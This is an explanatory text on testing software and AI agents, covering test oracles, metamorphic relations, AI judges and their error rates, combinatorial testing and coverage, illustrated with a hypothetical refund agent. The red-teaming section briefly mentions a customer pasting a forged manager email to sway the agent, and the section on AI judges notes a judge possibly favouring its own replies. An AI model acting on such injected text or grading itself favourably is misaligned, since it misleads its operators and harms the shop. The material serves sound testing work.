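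Guo and Wolfe turned the Model Spec into tests by identifying 225 clauses and writing 596 short conversations, each with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures don't measure how likely a model is to behave well in use, because there are fewer than three conversations per clause, most are simple everyday requests, and a trivial clause counts as much as a vital one. Guo and Wolfe advise readers to compare models section by section instead of taking the absolute scores too seriously. Even that comparison slightly favours newer models, because OpenAI trained the older ones before it wrote some of the rules.

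### The oracle problem before AI

Testers had trouble judging results long before language models existed. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discussed programs that people write to find answers they do not already know. For example, an engineer who writes a program to calculate the stresses in a new kind of bridge has no correct answer to compare with its output.

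*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, counted 694 publications on test oracles and related subjects between 1978 and 2012. Of these, 317 used formal specifications, 245 derived an oracle from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, 76 looked for obvious failures such as crashes, and 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle at all. The researchers still thought that automating oracles had received much less attention than automating test inputs. A program can generate a million inputs overnight, but somebody still has to know what should happen for each one. A team with 40,000 logged conversations has the same problem if nobody has judged whether the responses were correct.

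Barr and colleagues also defined two properties that an oracle should ideally have. Let *a* be a record of what the tester did and what the system did in response, D the oracle, and G an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is *sound* if it accepts only acceptable behaviour, written D(a) ⇒ G(a). It is *complete* if it accepts all acceptable behaviour, written G(a) ⇒ D(a). Either property is easy to achieve alone, because an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither oracle is useful. In general, a real oracle cannot have both properties.

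In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner uses terms from decision theory for the two mistakes a tester can make when judging a result. A *miss* is believing that the program passed when it did something wrong, and a *false alarm* is believing that it failed when it behaved properly. He therefore calls oracles heuristics, meaning tools that help people make decisions but sometimes lead to the wrong one.

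AI has made the oracle problem more common, though it did not create it. Much of an ordinary program consists of functions like `next_date`, whose correct output anyone can find with a calendar. A language model, however, can give many different valid replies to the same input, as *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* points out. The problem used to affect mainly scientific programmers and a few other specialists, but it now affects anyone who builds a chatbot.

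### Reference answers and executable checks

A *reference answer* is a correct result that the tester stores in advance. It works well when a question has only one answer, such as "What is the last day I can return this order?", and it catches every wrong date. For open-ended replies, an exact comparison produces false alarms nearly every time. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* describes a looser method in which software converts both texts into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. It is hard to decide how close is close enough. "You will get a refund" and "You will not get a refund" differ by one word and may come out as very similar, although they mean opposite things.

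Stored answers also go out of date. Barr and colleagues observe that expected results remain valid after a repair and need additions after a new feature, but that a change in the requirements makes some of them wrong. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 45, every stored answer that refuses a refund between day 31 and day 45 becomes wrong, and the tests will fail an agent for following the new policy. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec at least five times since September 2025. In the October 2026 version, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it removed most of the detailed rules on style. Any test of a deleted rule must now be removed too. Some reference answers are wrong from the beginning, including some in published benchmarks.

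An *executable check* is code that tests whether a result has particular properties. The code that looks for exactly one $80 refund in the payment records doesn't depend on the agent's wording, and it catches an agent that announces a refund it never made. It misses any error that nobody thought to check for. The simplest executable checks, such as whether a program crashes or its output has the right format, apply to almost any program and need no specification. They catch an agent that sends an empty message, but not one that sends $80 to a stranger in a correctly formatted transaction.

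*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* recommends different oracles for different parts of a product. Exact checks suit the ordinary code around the model. The part that assembles the prompt needs both exact checks and some judgement of meaning, and the model needs statistical evaluation. The parts also affect each other. If a formatting error in the ordinary code drops the delivery date from the prompt, the model may refuse a valid refund. A tester who sees only the refusal will probably blame the model, but a simple check of the prompt would have shown that the date was missing.

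### Comparing independent systems

In *differential testing*, a tester gives the same input to two systems that should agree and investigates when they don't. Davis and Weyuker introduced an early form that compares a program with a *pseudo-oracle*, a second version written by a different team, perhaps in another programming language. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems use a similar idea when they run several versions of a program at once and choose an output by vote.

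An engineer at the shop could write a short program that applies the refund policy to the order data. She could then run the agent and the program on 10,000 old requests and read only the ones where they disagree. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated. Exactly one of them is wrong in 18% of cases, and the comparison reveals these errors. Both are wrong in 1% of cases, and the comparison misses these errors because the only choices are to refund or refuse, so the two agree.

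This result depends on the mistakes being unrelated. If both systems are wrong about the same 8% of cases, they disagree in only 4%, and the comparison misses the 8%. Running the same model twice, or having several copies of it vote, is likely to be closer to this case. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles for software or act as oracles themselves. They give most credit to an independently developed reference program, less to comparisons among existing programs, and least to agreement among programs that the same language model wrote. They based this ranking on an argument about what can justify a verdict and did not measure error rates.

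Two systems can also make the same mistake because both got it from the same source. Liang and colleagues point out that if a model writes documentation from faulty code, tests based on that documentation still use the faulty code as the standard for correctness. At the shop, the agent and the engineer's program might both rely on the document that uses "delivery" for the day a parcel leaves the warehouse. Both would then produce the same wrong deadline every time.

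### Metamorphic relations

A *metamorphic relation* links the outputs for related inputs, so a tester can check it without knowing the right output for any of them. Barr and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calculates the exponential function e^x. The program's results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1. Relations can also be non-numerical. For example, a search engine should find at least as many pages for "kettle OR toaster" as for "kettle" alone.

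For the refund agent, one relation is that the politeness of the request should not affect the decision. Another is that a more recent delivery should never turn a refund into a refusal. The table shows the results of testing both relations on three versions of the agent. One version retrieves last year's policy, which has a limit of 14 days instead of 30.

| Request about the dented $80 kettle | Agent that follows the policy | Agent that gives in to angry customers | Agent with last year's policy |
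|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, delivered 17 days ago | Refund | Refund | Refusal |
| Polite, delivered 17 days ago | Refund | Refusal | Refusal |
| Polite, delivered 10 days ago | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Same decision for both tones | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| More recent delivery does no harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tone relation exposes the agent that gives in to angry customers, without anyone having to look up the policy. But the agent with last year's policy satisfies both relations while refusing a customer who is entitled to her money, because it makes the same mistake every time. An agent that refused every customer would pass for the same reason.

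One known answer solves much of this problem. If the tester establishes that the polite customer on day 17 should get a refund, the outdated agent fails immediately. The tone relation then extends that answer to messages that are angry, full of typing errors or in Spanish. A few carefully checked answers can therefore support hundreds of tests.

A metamorphic relation may be faulty. Testers often use a language model to rewrite a request, and it might change "the kettle arrived dented" to "the kettle is dented", which leaves unclear who dented it. The system could then reasonably make a different decision, and the test would raise a false alarm. Choosing relations also takes knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that a refund depends on the date but not on the customer's tone. Barr and colleagues called the automatic discovery of relations the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing.

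Language models can also make different decisions on the same request from one run to the next. Researchers had already met this problem in other learning systems, and Barr and colleagues describe two responses: requiring something weaker than equality, such as an overlap between two sets of results, or comparing many runs statistically. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* proposes something similar for models that write code. A tester gives the model 100 descriptions of the same function, such as "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order", and expects at least 95% of the resulting programs to work, though their style may vary. This test also catches a model that is consistently wrong, because it checks that each program works, not only that the programs agree.

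### Human raters

When no automatic oracle is good enough, a person has to read the output. A human rater can notice problems that the written requirements don't cover, such as a reply that is accurate but insulting. The main drawback is the time this takes. At three minutes per conversation, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, to rate the shop's 40,000 conversations.

People also make mistakes. Daikon is a tool that infers rules that always seem to hold when a program runs, and some of those rules are wrong. In an experiment by Staats and colleagues, cited by Barr and colleagues, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs. Raters also disagree with each other, as the two researchers who classified agent tests for Hasan and colleagues did.

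Written criteria make a rater's verdict easier to defend. Mughal and Bilal count any lasting description of intended behaviour as a specification, whoever wrote it, and distinguish it from a criterion that a person supplies for a single judgement. If a rater fails a reply for being "cold" and no written criterion defines the word, the developer has nothing to look up, and another rater may pass the same reply. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution that needs rulings on cases its writers did not foresee. A shop can handle disagreements between raters the same way, by deciding the case once and adding the decision to the policy.

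### Language models as judges

A second language model can read the same conversation in seconds and give a verdict, an arrangement developers call "LLM as a judge". Mughal and Bilal argue that the name describes how a verdict is produced but not why anyone should trust it. A judge may return "pass" whether or not its prompt includes the shop's refund policy. If the policy is included, the judge can cite the sentence that the agent broke. If the prompt only asks "Is this reply correct?", the judge has to rely on its training, which probably included the refund policies of many other shops.

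Just over half of the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review used no specification. The review covers the use of language models to test other software, not tests of language models themselves, so the proportion may differ in AI evaluation. Mughal and Bilal also found that researchers usually assessed an oracle by how closely it resembled a known one, and less often by whether it caught planted faults.

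Simple agreement with human raters can be a misleading measure of a judge. If 95% of an agent's replies are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with a perfect human rater 95% of the time while missing every bad reply.

Guo and Wolfe took more care with their judge, GPT-5 Thinking. Its prompt includes the whole Model Spec, the conversation and the note on what counts as compliance. The judge scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes only if the median is 6 or 7. To check the notes, the team wrote sample replies for every conversation, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared the labels with the judge's verdicts. When the two differed, a reviewer looked for an error in the note, in the judge's reading of it or in the human label. The notes made the judge more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec alone should have been enough.

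However, the judge, GPT-5 Thinking, gave itself the highest score, 89%, two points more than it gave the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. It may follow the Model Spec better, or it may prefer replies that resemble its own. Scoring each reply five times can't show which is true, because repetition reduces the effect of random variation but not of a consistent preference. Scores from another company's model would be a useful comparison, as long as the two judges don't share preferences.

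A tester can apply metamorphic relations to an AI judge. When the judge chooses the better of two replies, swapping their order should not change its choice. Adding a sentence with no information should not raise a reply's score. A judge that fails these tests is unreliable, but one that passes may still be wrong about whether a reply is correct.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

A judge's errors change the scores in a predictable way. Let *p* be the true pass rate, meaning the share of replies that are really right. Let *s* be the chance that the judge passes a right reply, and *f* the chance that it passes a wrong one. A complete oracle has s = 1 and a sound one has f = 0. The judge's passes consist of right replies that it correctly accepts and wrong replies that it misses:

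observed pass rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose s is 0.95 and f is 0.20, and the judge reads 1,000 replies from each of two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 50% |
| Right replies that the judge passes | 570 of 600 | 475 of 500 |
| Wrong replies that the judge passes | 80 of 400 | 100 of 500 |
| Observed pass rate | 65% | 57.5% |

Both systems look better than they are, and the measured gap between them is 7.5 points instead of 10. The measured gap is always the true gap multiplied by s − f, which is 0.75 here. Judging more replies doesn't correct this, because the judge makes the same proportion of mistakes in a larger sample.

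Somebody who knows s and f can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

For System A this gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 60%. The correction can noticeably change published results. If OpenAI's judge had these error rates, which is purely an assumption, GPT-4o's 72% would become about 69% and GPT-5 Thinking's 89% would become 92%. The gap between them would grow from 17 points to nearly 23.

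The shop has to estimate s and f by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of replies, which adds uncertainty. With 200 wrong replies in the sample, an estimate of 0.20 for f is compatible with true values between about 0.145 and 0.255. System A's corrected pass rate could then be from 57% to 63%, even if the estimate of s were exact and the human labels contained no mistakes.

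The correction also goes wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. Suppose System B writes more persuasively, so the judge passes 40% of its wrong replies instead of 20%. System B's observed pass rate rises to 67.5%, and it appears better than System A even though it is worse. The shop therefore needs a separate labelled sample for each system it compares, and a new sample whenever it changes the model or the judge.

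A judge like this one cannot reliably find rare failures. If a shop that tolerates one wrongful payment in 10,000 refund requests used the judge to find that payment, the judge would flag about 500 conversations in which the agent did nothing wrong and have a one-in-five chance of missing the wrongful payment. A few lines of code that compare each payment with the order date, the amount and the identity check would be a much better oracle.

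## Choosing test cases and measuring coverage

Even a perfect oracle can check only the cases it is given. If the shop used only its 300 easy tasks, the results would not show whether the agent ignored the refund limits, however careful the grading.

### Collected tasks and designed tests

Most benchmark builders collect their tasks rather than designing them. SWE-bench Verified is realistic because its tasks come from real problem reports, but its mix of tasks depends on what people happened to report. A tester who designs a test starts from a rule or a risk and picks an input that could expose a particular mistake.

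The difference matters most for rare cases. If 20 of the shop's 40,000 logged conversations concern an order from 30 or 31 days ago, a random sample of 300 conversations has an 86% chance of containing none of them. A tester who has read the policy would write both cases in a few minutes.

The random sample is still the better guide to how the agent treats ordinary customers, as long as it reflects real use. The pass rate on a designed suite doesn't measure this, because the tester deliberately chose awkward cases. An agent that passes 80% of them is not necessarily failing one customer in five. The shop needs both kinds of test and should report their scores separately.

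### Equivalence classes, boundary values and decision tables

An *equivalence class* is a set of inputs that the system should treat alike, so a tester can try one and assume the others behave the same way. The refund policy has two classes of delivery dates (up to 30 days ago and earlier than that) and two classes of amounts (up to $100 and above $100).

*Boundary value analysis* means testing at the edges of the classes, because programmers often write "less than" when they mean "less than or equal to". The engineer who found two serious defects in an afternoon used this technique when she tried days 30 and 31, and amounts of $100.00 and $100.01.

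Equivalence classes are less dependable with a language model. A line of code that compares the number of days with 30 can't treat day 12 differently from day 13. A model that reads the date in a message and works out the answer itself might treat them differently, and it might also apply the limit less strictly to a wedding dress than to a kettle. Its mistakes may also occur far from the limit. So the tester has to know which part of the agent makes the decision. A test on each side of the limit will catch the usual mistakes if code checks the date, but if the model checks it, the tester should try several dates from each class in several wordings.

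A *decision table* lists the combinations of conditions in a policy and the right action for each.

| Delivered within 30 days | Identity verified | Amount above $100 | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Issue the refund |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask a human for approval |
| Yes | No | Either | Ask for proof of identity and pay nothing |
| No | Yes | Either | Refuse and name the 30-day rule |
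| No | No | Either | The policy doesn't say |

The tester writes at least one test for each row, but has trouble with the last row. The policy requires an identity check before a refund, but doesn't specify whether the agent may discuss an order with somebody it hasn't identified. A plain refusal would reveal to a stranger roughly when the parcel arrived. The shop now has to decide what the agent should do, and it found this gap in the policy before running any tests.

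### Testing pairs of conditions

The agent might handle a refund differently because of factors that shouldn't matter. Four such factors are the language (English, Spanish or German), the user's role (customer or shop employee), the agent's tools (order lookup only, or order lookup and refunds) and the length of the conversation (short or long). Together they give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations.

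Running 24 tests is easy, but the number multiplies with every new factor. In *pairwise testing*, the tester only makes sure that every pair of values from different factors appears in at least one test. Six tests are enough here. The code in the last column gives the role, tools and length as bits, with 0 for the first value of each factor and 1 for the second.

| Test | Language | Role | Tools | Length | Code |
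|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Customer | Look up only | Short | 000 |
| 2 | English | Employee | Issue refunds | Long | 111 |
| 3 | Spanish | Customer | Look up only | Long | 001 |
| 4 | Spanish | Employee | Issue refunds | Short | 110 |
| 5 | German | Customer | Issue refunds | Short | 010 |
| 6 | German | Employee | Look up only | Long | 101 |

The two codes for each language are opposites, so each language occurs with both values of every other factor. For any two positions in the code, all four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) also appear in the column. Covering every pair takes at least six tests, because language and role alone make six pairs and each test covers only one of them.

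Suppose the agent loses track, during long conversations, of whether it has verified the customer, and pays anyway. This failure occurs only when a customer, rather than an employee who has already logged in, uses the refund tool in a long conversation, which is code 011. No test in the table has that code, although each pair of its values appears: a customer with the refund tool in test 5, a customer in a long conversation in test 3, and the refund tool in a long conversation in test 2. The suite therefore misses a fault that could send money to strangers, even though it covers every pair.

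Twelve tests cover every set of three values. English and German each get 000, 011, 101 and 110, and Spanish gets the other four codes, so the dangerous combination now occurs twice. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, uses the first four codes to test three on-off switches.

The guide also explains how the size of such a suite grows. For *n* factors with *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of *t* values is roughly proportional to

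vᵗ · log n

The number of tests needed grows slowly as factors are added, but quickly as the combinations to be covered include more factors. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests can cover every combination of values for any three settings. For 34 settings, with about 17 billion combinations, 33 tests give the same coverage.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether pairs are enough depends on how many conditions must coincide for real software to fail. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from the development of a large scientific data system at NASA and compared the results with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The NASA percentages below come from NIST's guide.

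| Software | Failures that needed one or two conditions | Most conditions any failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| NASA data system | 93% (67% needed only one) | Between four and six |
| Medical devices | 97% | Four |
| Mozilla and Apache | More than 70% | Six |

Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. In the NASA system, tests of every pair of factors could have missed about 7% of the failures, and tests of every set of three about 2%.

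These studies include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. A failure that requires eight conditions may never be noticed, and about two-thirds of the medical recalls lacked enough detail to count the conditions. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly addresses this problem. It reports that in multiple studies, tests of every combination of four to six values found all the faults that exhaustive testing found. Exhaustive testing doesn't depend on anyone happening to notice a failure, but it is practical only for programs with few possible inputs.

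One of the older cases was Remote Agent, an AI system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study in which tests of every pair of inputs found over 80% of the correctness and convergence flaws in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Remote Agent was an expert system, though, not a trained neural network.

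There is much less evidence that most failures in trained models need only a few factors. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks against combined disturbances, assumes this as part of its method. Researchers have still borrowed the technique. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a tool called LV-CIT that covers combinations of the labels an image can have, such as "dog" and "bicycle". But according to *TestifAI*, earlier work of this kind aimed for varied inputs and did not model how the factors together affect a network's behaviour.

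### Pairwise testing of models that read images

Wan and Wang (2026) make the most direct comparison in *M3-Test*. They gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs, then damaged the photographs in five ways (such as blur) and the questions in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. This made 20 damaged versions of each photograph and 20 of each question. They ran all 400 combinations, so they could work out what any smaller suite would have missed.

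A model can pass every test of a single kind of damage and still fail when two kinds occur together. Qwen3-VL answered 658 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. For 25.84% of these questions, at least one of the 400 combinations produced a wrong answer. Only about 0.4% of the answers across all combinations were wrong, so an average accuracy of about 99.6% would hide how many questions were affected.

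Wan and Wang then compared ways to choose 25 combinations per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.65% | 40.32% | 43.18% | 43.71% |
| To cover every pair of values | 51.26% | 55.36% | 52.65% | 57.05% |
| Strongest damage first | 60.67% | 67.52% | 65.16% | 67.65% |
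| Where the other three models had failed most | 65.92% | 78.63% | 80.00% | 80.20% |

Pairwise testing beat random choice for every model, but starting with the strongest damage worked better. Wan and Wang explain that the failures clustered at particular combinations of all four factors (the two kinds of damage and the strength of each). A suite built to cover pairs isn't designed to test those combinations early.

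Records from testing other models were even more useful, at least for the three newer models. For BLIP-2, their advantage over starting with the strongest damage was small enough to be due to chance. Collecting these records from scratch took at least 327,000 model calls. A team that has already tested several models can reuse its old results instead, but this doesn't help a team testing its first agent.

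All four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might fail less often or in different places. The interaction rule also may not apply to agents. Kuhn and colleagues warned that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a conversation is such a sequence. The combination 011 might also make an agent fail in only one run out of five, so a single test would usually pass. A pairwise suite spreads a small number of tests over many conditions, but it gives little assurance about the combinations it leaves out.

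### CheckList and tests of capabilities

In 2020 Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues brought this style of test design to language models with a method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid, with a row for each capability that the model needs and a column for each of three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the result, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should push the result one way. The last two types are metamorphic relations under other names. Part of a grid for the refund agent might look like this:

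| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | "It came on 3 May" leads to the right deadline | "3 May" and "May 3rd" lead to the same decision | A later delivery never turns a refund into a refusal |
| Negation | "I do not want a refund, just a new lid" leads to no payment | "Do not" and "don't" lead to the same decision | Adding "not" to "I want a refund" never makes a payment more likely |

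An empty cell marks something nobody has tested. CheckList's software also fills in templates such as "I want to return my [product]", so one idea can produce hundreds of tests.

In a study by CheckList's creators, practitioners who used it wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment analysis model also found new bugs with CheckList, although it had already tested the model extensively. The creators of a method are not neutral judges of it, but the second result is hard to dismiss because the team already had good reason to look for those bugs.

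Other researchers extended the idea. Wan and Wang mention CARETS, which uses paired tests of capabilities for models that answer questions about images. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* proposes a similar grid for prompts, covering task type, language style and complexity. Agent developers don't seem to have widely adopted this approach, since Hasan and colleagues found that only about 1% of tests concerned prompts. This may be partly because CheckList suits models with short, definite outputs, such as "positive" or "negative", whereas a chatbot's reply to each test also needs an oracle.

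### Exploratory testing and red teaming

A tester can put a condition in a table only if she has thought of it. Few people would include "the customer pastes a forged email from the shop's manager" before seeing someone try it. Exploratory testers and red-teamers can discover such conditions while testing.

Once the explorers have found a problem, the team can turn it into a designed test. It saves the forged email, makes versions in Spanish, in German and with a different sender, and reruns them all after each change to the agent. The tables can also show the explorers where to look. If the team can run only the six pairwise tests, long conversations with customers who want money are a good use of an hour of exploration, because the six tests omit them.

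If a red team reports no problems after a week of testing an agent, the organization needs a list of what the team tried. Without that list, the organization can't tell whether the agent is robust or the team tried too narrow a range of attacks.

### Code coverage and planted faults

*Coverage* is the share of some defined set that a test suite exercises. The set can be the rows of a decision table or the pairs of values in a combinatorial design. Programmers usually measure the coverage of code. The refund agent's harness might contain these three lines:

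```
pay = False
if days <= 30 and verified and (amount <= 100 or approved):
    pay = True
```

*Line coverage* is the share of lines that the tests run. The request about the $80 kettle from 17 days ago runs all three lines, so one test achieves 100%. *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. The "if" has two outcomes, and this request produces only one, so the suite needs a second test with a request that the code rejects.

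Neither measure shows whether each of the four conditions affects the outcome. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which the aviation industry uses for its most critical software, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Five tests are enough for this decision.

| Test | Days | Verified | Amount | Approved | Pays | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
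| 1 | 17 | Yes | $80 | No | Yes | Starting point |
| 2 | 40 | Yes | $80 | No | No | The date matters (compare test 1) |
| 3 | 17 | No | $80 | No | No | Identity matters (compare test 1) |
| 4 | 17 | Yes | $900 | No | No | The amount matters (compare test 1) |
| 5 | 17 | Yes | $900 | Yes | Yes | Approval matters (compare test 4) |

All these measures count what the tests ran, and a test can run a line without checking its result. *Mutation testing* addresses this by planting small faults in the code, one at a time, and rerunning the tests, and the same trick can be played on a benchmark. The *mutation score* is the share of planted faults, or mutants, that make at least one test fail. Here are four mutants of the refund code:

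| Planted fault | Do the five tests notice? |
|---|---|
| "or" becomes "and" | Yes, because test 1 no longer pays |
| "amount <= 100" becomes "amount <= 1000" | Yes, because test 4 now pays |
| "days <= 30" becomes "days < 30" | No |
| "amount <= 100" becomes "amount < 100" | No |

The suite has full MC/DC coverage but a mutation score of only 50%. One boundary test, in which a verified customer asks for exactly $100.00 on day 30, would catch both remaining faults. No measure of this code would reveal the missing exception for customers in hospital, because the exception has no line of code to measure.

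### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Many teams set a target such as 80% line coverage, assuming that a suite with higher coverage finds more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this assumption on five large Java programs. They assembled 31,000 test suites of various sizes from the programs' existing tests, measured each suite's coverage and counted the planted faults it caught.

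Test suites with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection usually dropped to low to moderate, according to the conclusions quoted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021). Stricter forms of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. The quoted paper recommended using coverage to find poorly tested code, not as a quality target. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated With Test Suite Effectiveness*, the programmer dforshner (2015) was not very surprised by these results and preferred to spend his testing time on common paths and important requirements.

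*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which other researchers presented at the same conference, objects to the comparison because developers seldom choose between several suites for one program. They have one suite and want to know whether it is good. Across a large set of open-source projects, the study found that statement coverage (nearly the same as line coverage) predicted the detection of planted faults better than branch or path coverage did.

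Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, later argued that researchers should not hold suite size fixed in this way. Their objection makes sense for a programmer who adds tests because the coverage report shows a gap. Measuring coverage leads her to expand the suite, so comparing suites of equal size leaves out part of the benefit.

Planted faults, or mutants, are also only a substitute for real ones. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared the two using 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for coverage. A mutation score is therefore better evidence of a suite's ability to catch real faults than a coverage figure is, though it takes far more computing time.

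The disagreement is mostly about high coverage. Nobody disputes that low coverage is a problem, because a test can't reveal a wrong result from a line it never runs.

### Neuron coverage

A trained model's rules are not written as lines of code, so researchers looked for something else to count. In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage* with a tool called DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, or small calculating units, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test suite. DeepXplore combined coverage with differential testing by searching for inputs that activated new neurons and made several similar networks disagree.

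Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. A line of code that no test has run may contain a wrong rule that nobody has noticed. A single neuron usually doesn't hold a complete rule, and a model can make a mistake through neurons that were all active in earlier tests. Later studies also found practical problems. Wan and Wang cite one in which raising neuron coverage was not associated with finding more defects.

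In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied seven versions of neuron coverage on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They first tested whether coverage responds to errors. Inputs that made a model fail raised coverage only 0.32% more than harmlessly altered inputs did. Coverage rose mainly because an input was new, whether or not the model got it wrong.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 inputs from one category, 5,000 from the same category and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage ranked the three sets correctly in 30 of 33 cases. But the absolute values can mislead. With a low threshold, the 2,500 inputs from one category already activated 99.9% of BERT's neurons, so a team could have reported almost complete coverage after testing only those inputs.

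The third experiment used coverage to guide the search for failures. A program altered sentences at random, for instance by replacing words with synonyms. If an altered sentence increased coverage, the program kept it to alter further. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated inputs changed the model's answer despite having a similar meaning to the original.

| Method | Inputs that changed the answer |
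|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by basic neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by three kinds of coverage together | 2,045 |

The basic measure found 15 more than random changes did, a difference that chance could easily produce. The combination found 456 more, or 4.56 percentage points, but took about 265 seconds longer. At its current rate, the random method would need about 2,900 extra inputs to find as many. If it can make and check those inputs in less than 265 seconds, the guidance isn't worth the extra time.

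Neuron coverage has thus become a rough measure of how varied a test set is. Calculating it requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model doesn't have. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* suggests measuring variety without that access, by grouping prompts with similar meanings and checking that the tests include some from each group. The shop could group the prompts in its logged conversations and might find that no test mentions gift cards. Neuron coverage once looked just as plausible a predictor of failures, so this measure may not predict them either.

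### Coverage of the code around the model

The agent harness is ordinary code, so ordinary coverage applies to it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured ten popular open-source agents, especially the code that depends directly or indirectly on the model's output. In the refund agent, this would include the code that reads the model's request to pay $80 and decides whether to carry it out. On average, such code made up 22.35% of a project's lines and 31.71% of its branches.

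| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| Browser Use | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average of all ten, model-dependent code | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |
| Average of all ten, whole project | 49.48% | 36.84% | Not measured |

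On average, the tests missed about two-thirds of the faults planted in the model-dependent code. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. About 26% were in code that the tests ran, but the tests still passed, so measuring coverage alone would not reveal that they had missed these faults.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that this code gets too little attention for its importance. This is fair, but the figures don't show that developers neglect it compared with the rest of their projects. Its line coverage is lower than the projects' overall average, but its branch coverage is higher (41.18% against 36.84%). The study covered only agents with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub and a working test suite, so less popular agents may well be tested less thoroughly.

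The agents differ much more than these averages suggest. The researchers looked into why and found that Kimi Code's developers had written reusable *mocks*, stand-ins for the model that return prepared replies in the right format and order. With a mock, a tester can make the "model" request a $900 refund and check that the harness refuses to pay without approval. The test is cheap to run and gives the same result every time. OpenClaw's tests also contain many mocks, but its developers tend to build them separately for each test, which makes it harder to reach code that runs only after several steps.

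Code is easiest to test when its inputs are clearly defined. In a sample of 700 decisions that depended on model output, the tests exercised every outcome for 38.18% of those that handled tool requests, but for only 14.29% of those about coordinating the agent's work, such as what to do next. A tool request has a fixed format that a tester can copy, while a decision halfway through a task depends on everything that has happened so far.

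*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, recommends combining mocks with detailed records of each step the agent takes. A test can then check those steps as well as the final reply, and a failure points to the part that caused it. A mock can't show how often the real model would ask for $900, so the team still has to evaluate the model.

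Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code. It gives the model information about how the parts of the harness fit together, so that the tests use realistic data. In two hours per project, it raised the line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25.84 percentage points. It found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, at a cost of about $82. Eighty-eight of the bugs were new, and developers had confirmed 69 of these when the paper appeared. The researchers could not report the 11 new bugs in Roo Code because its repository had closed.

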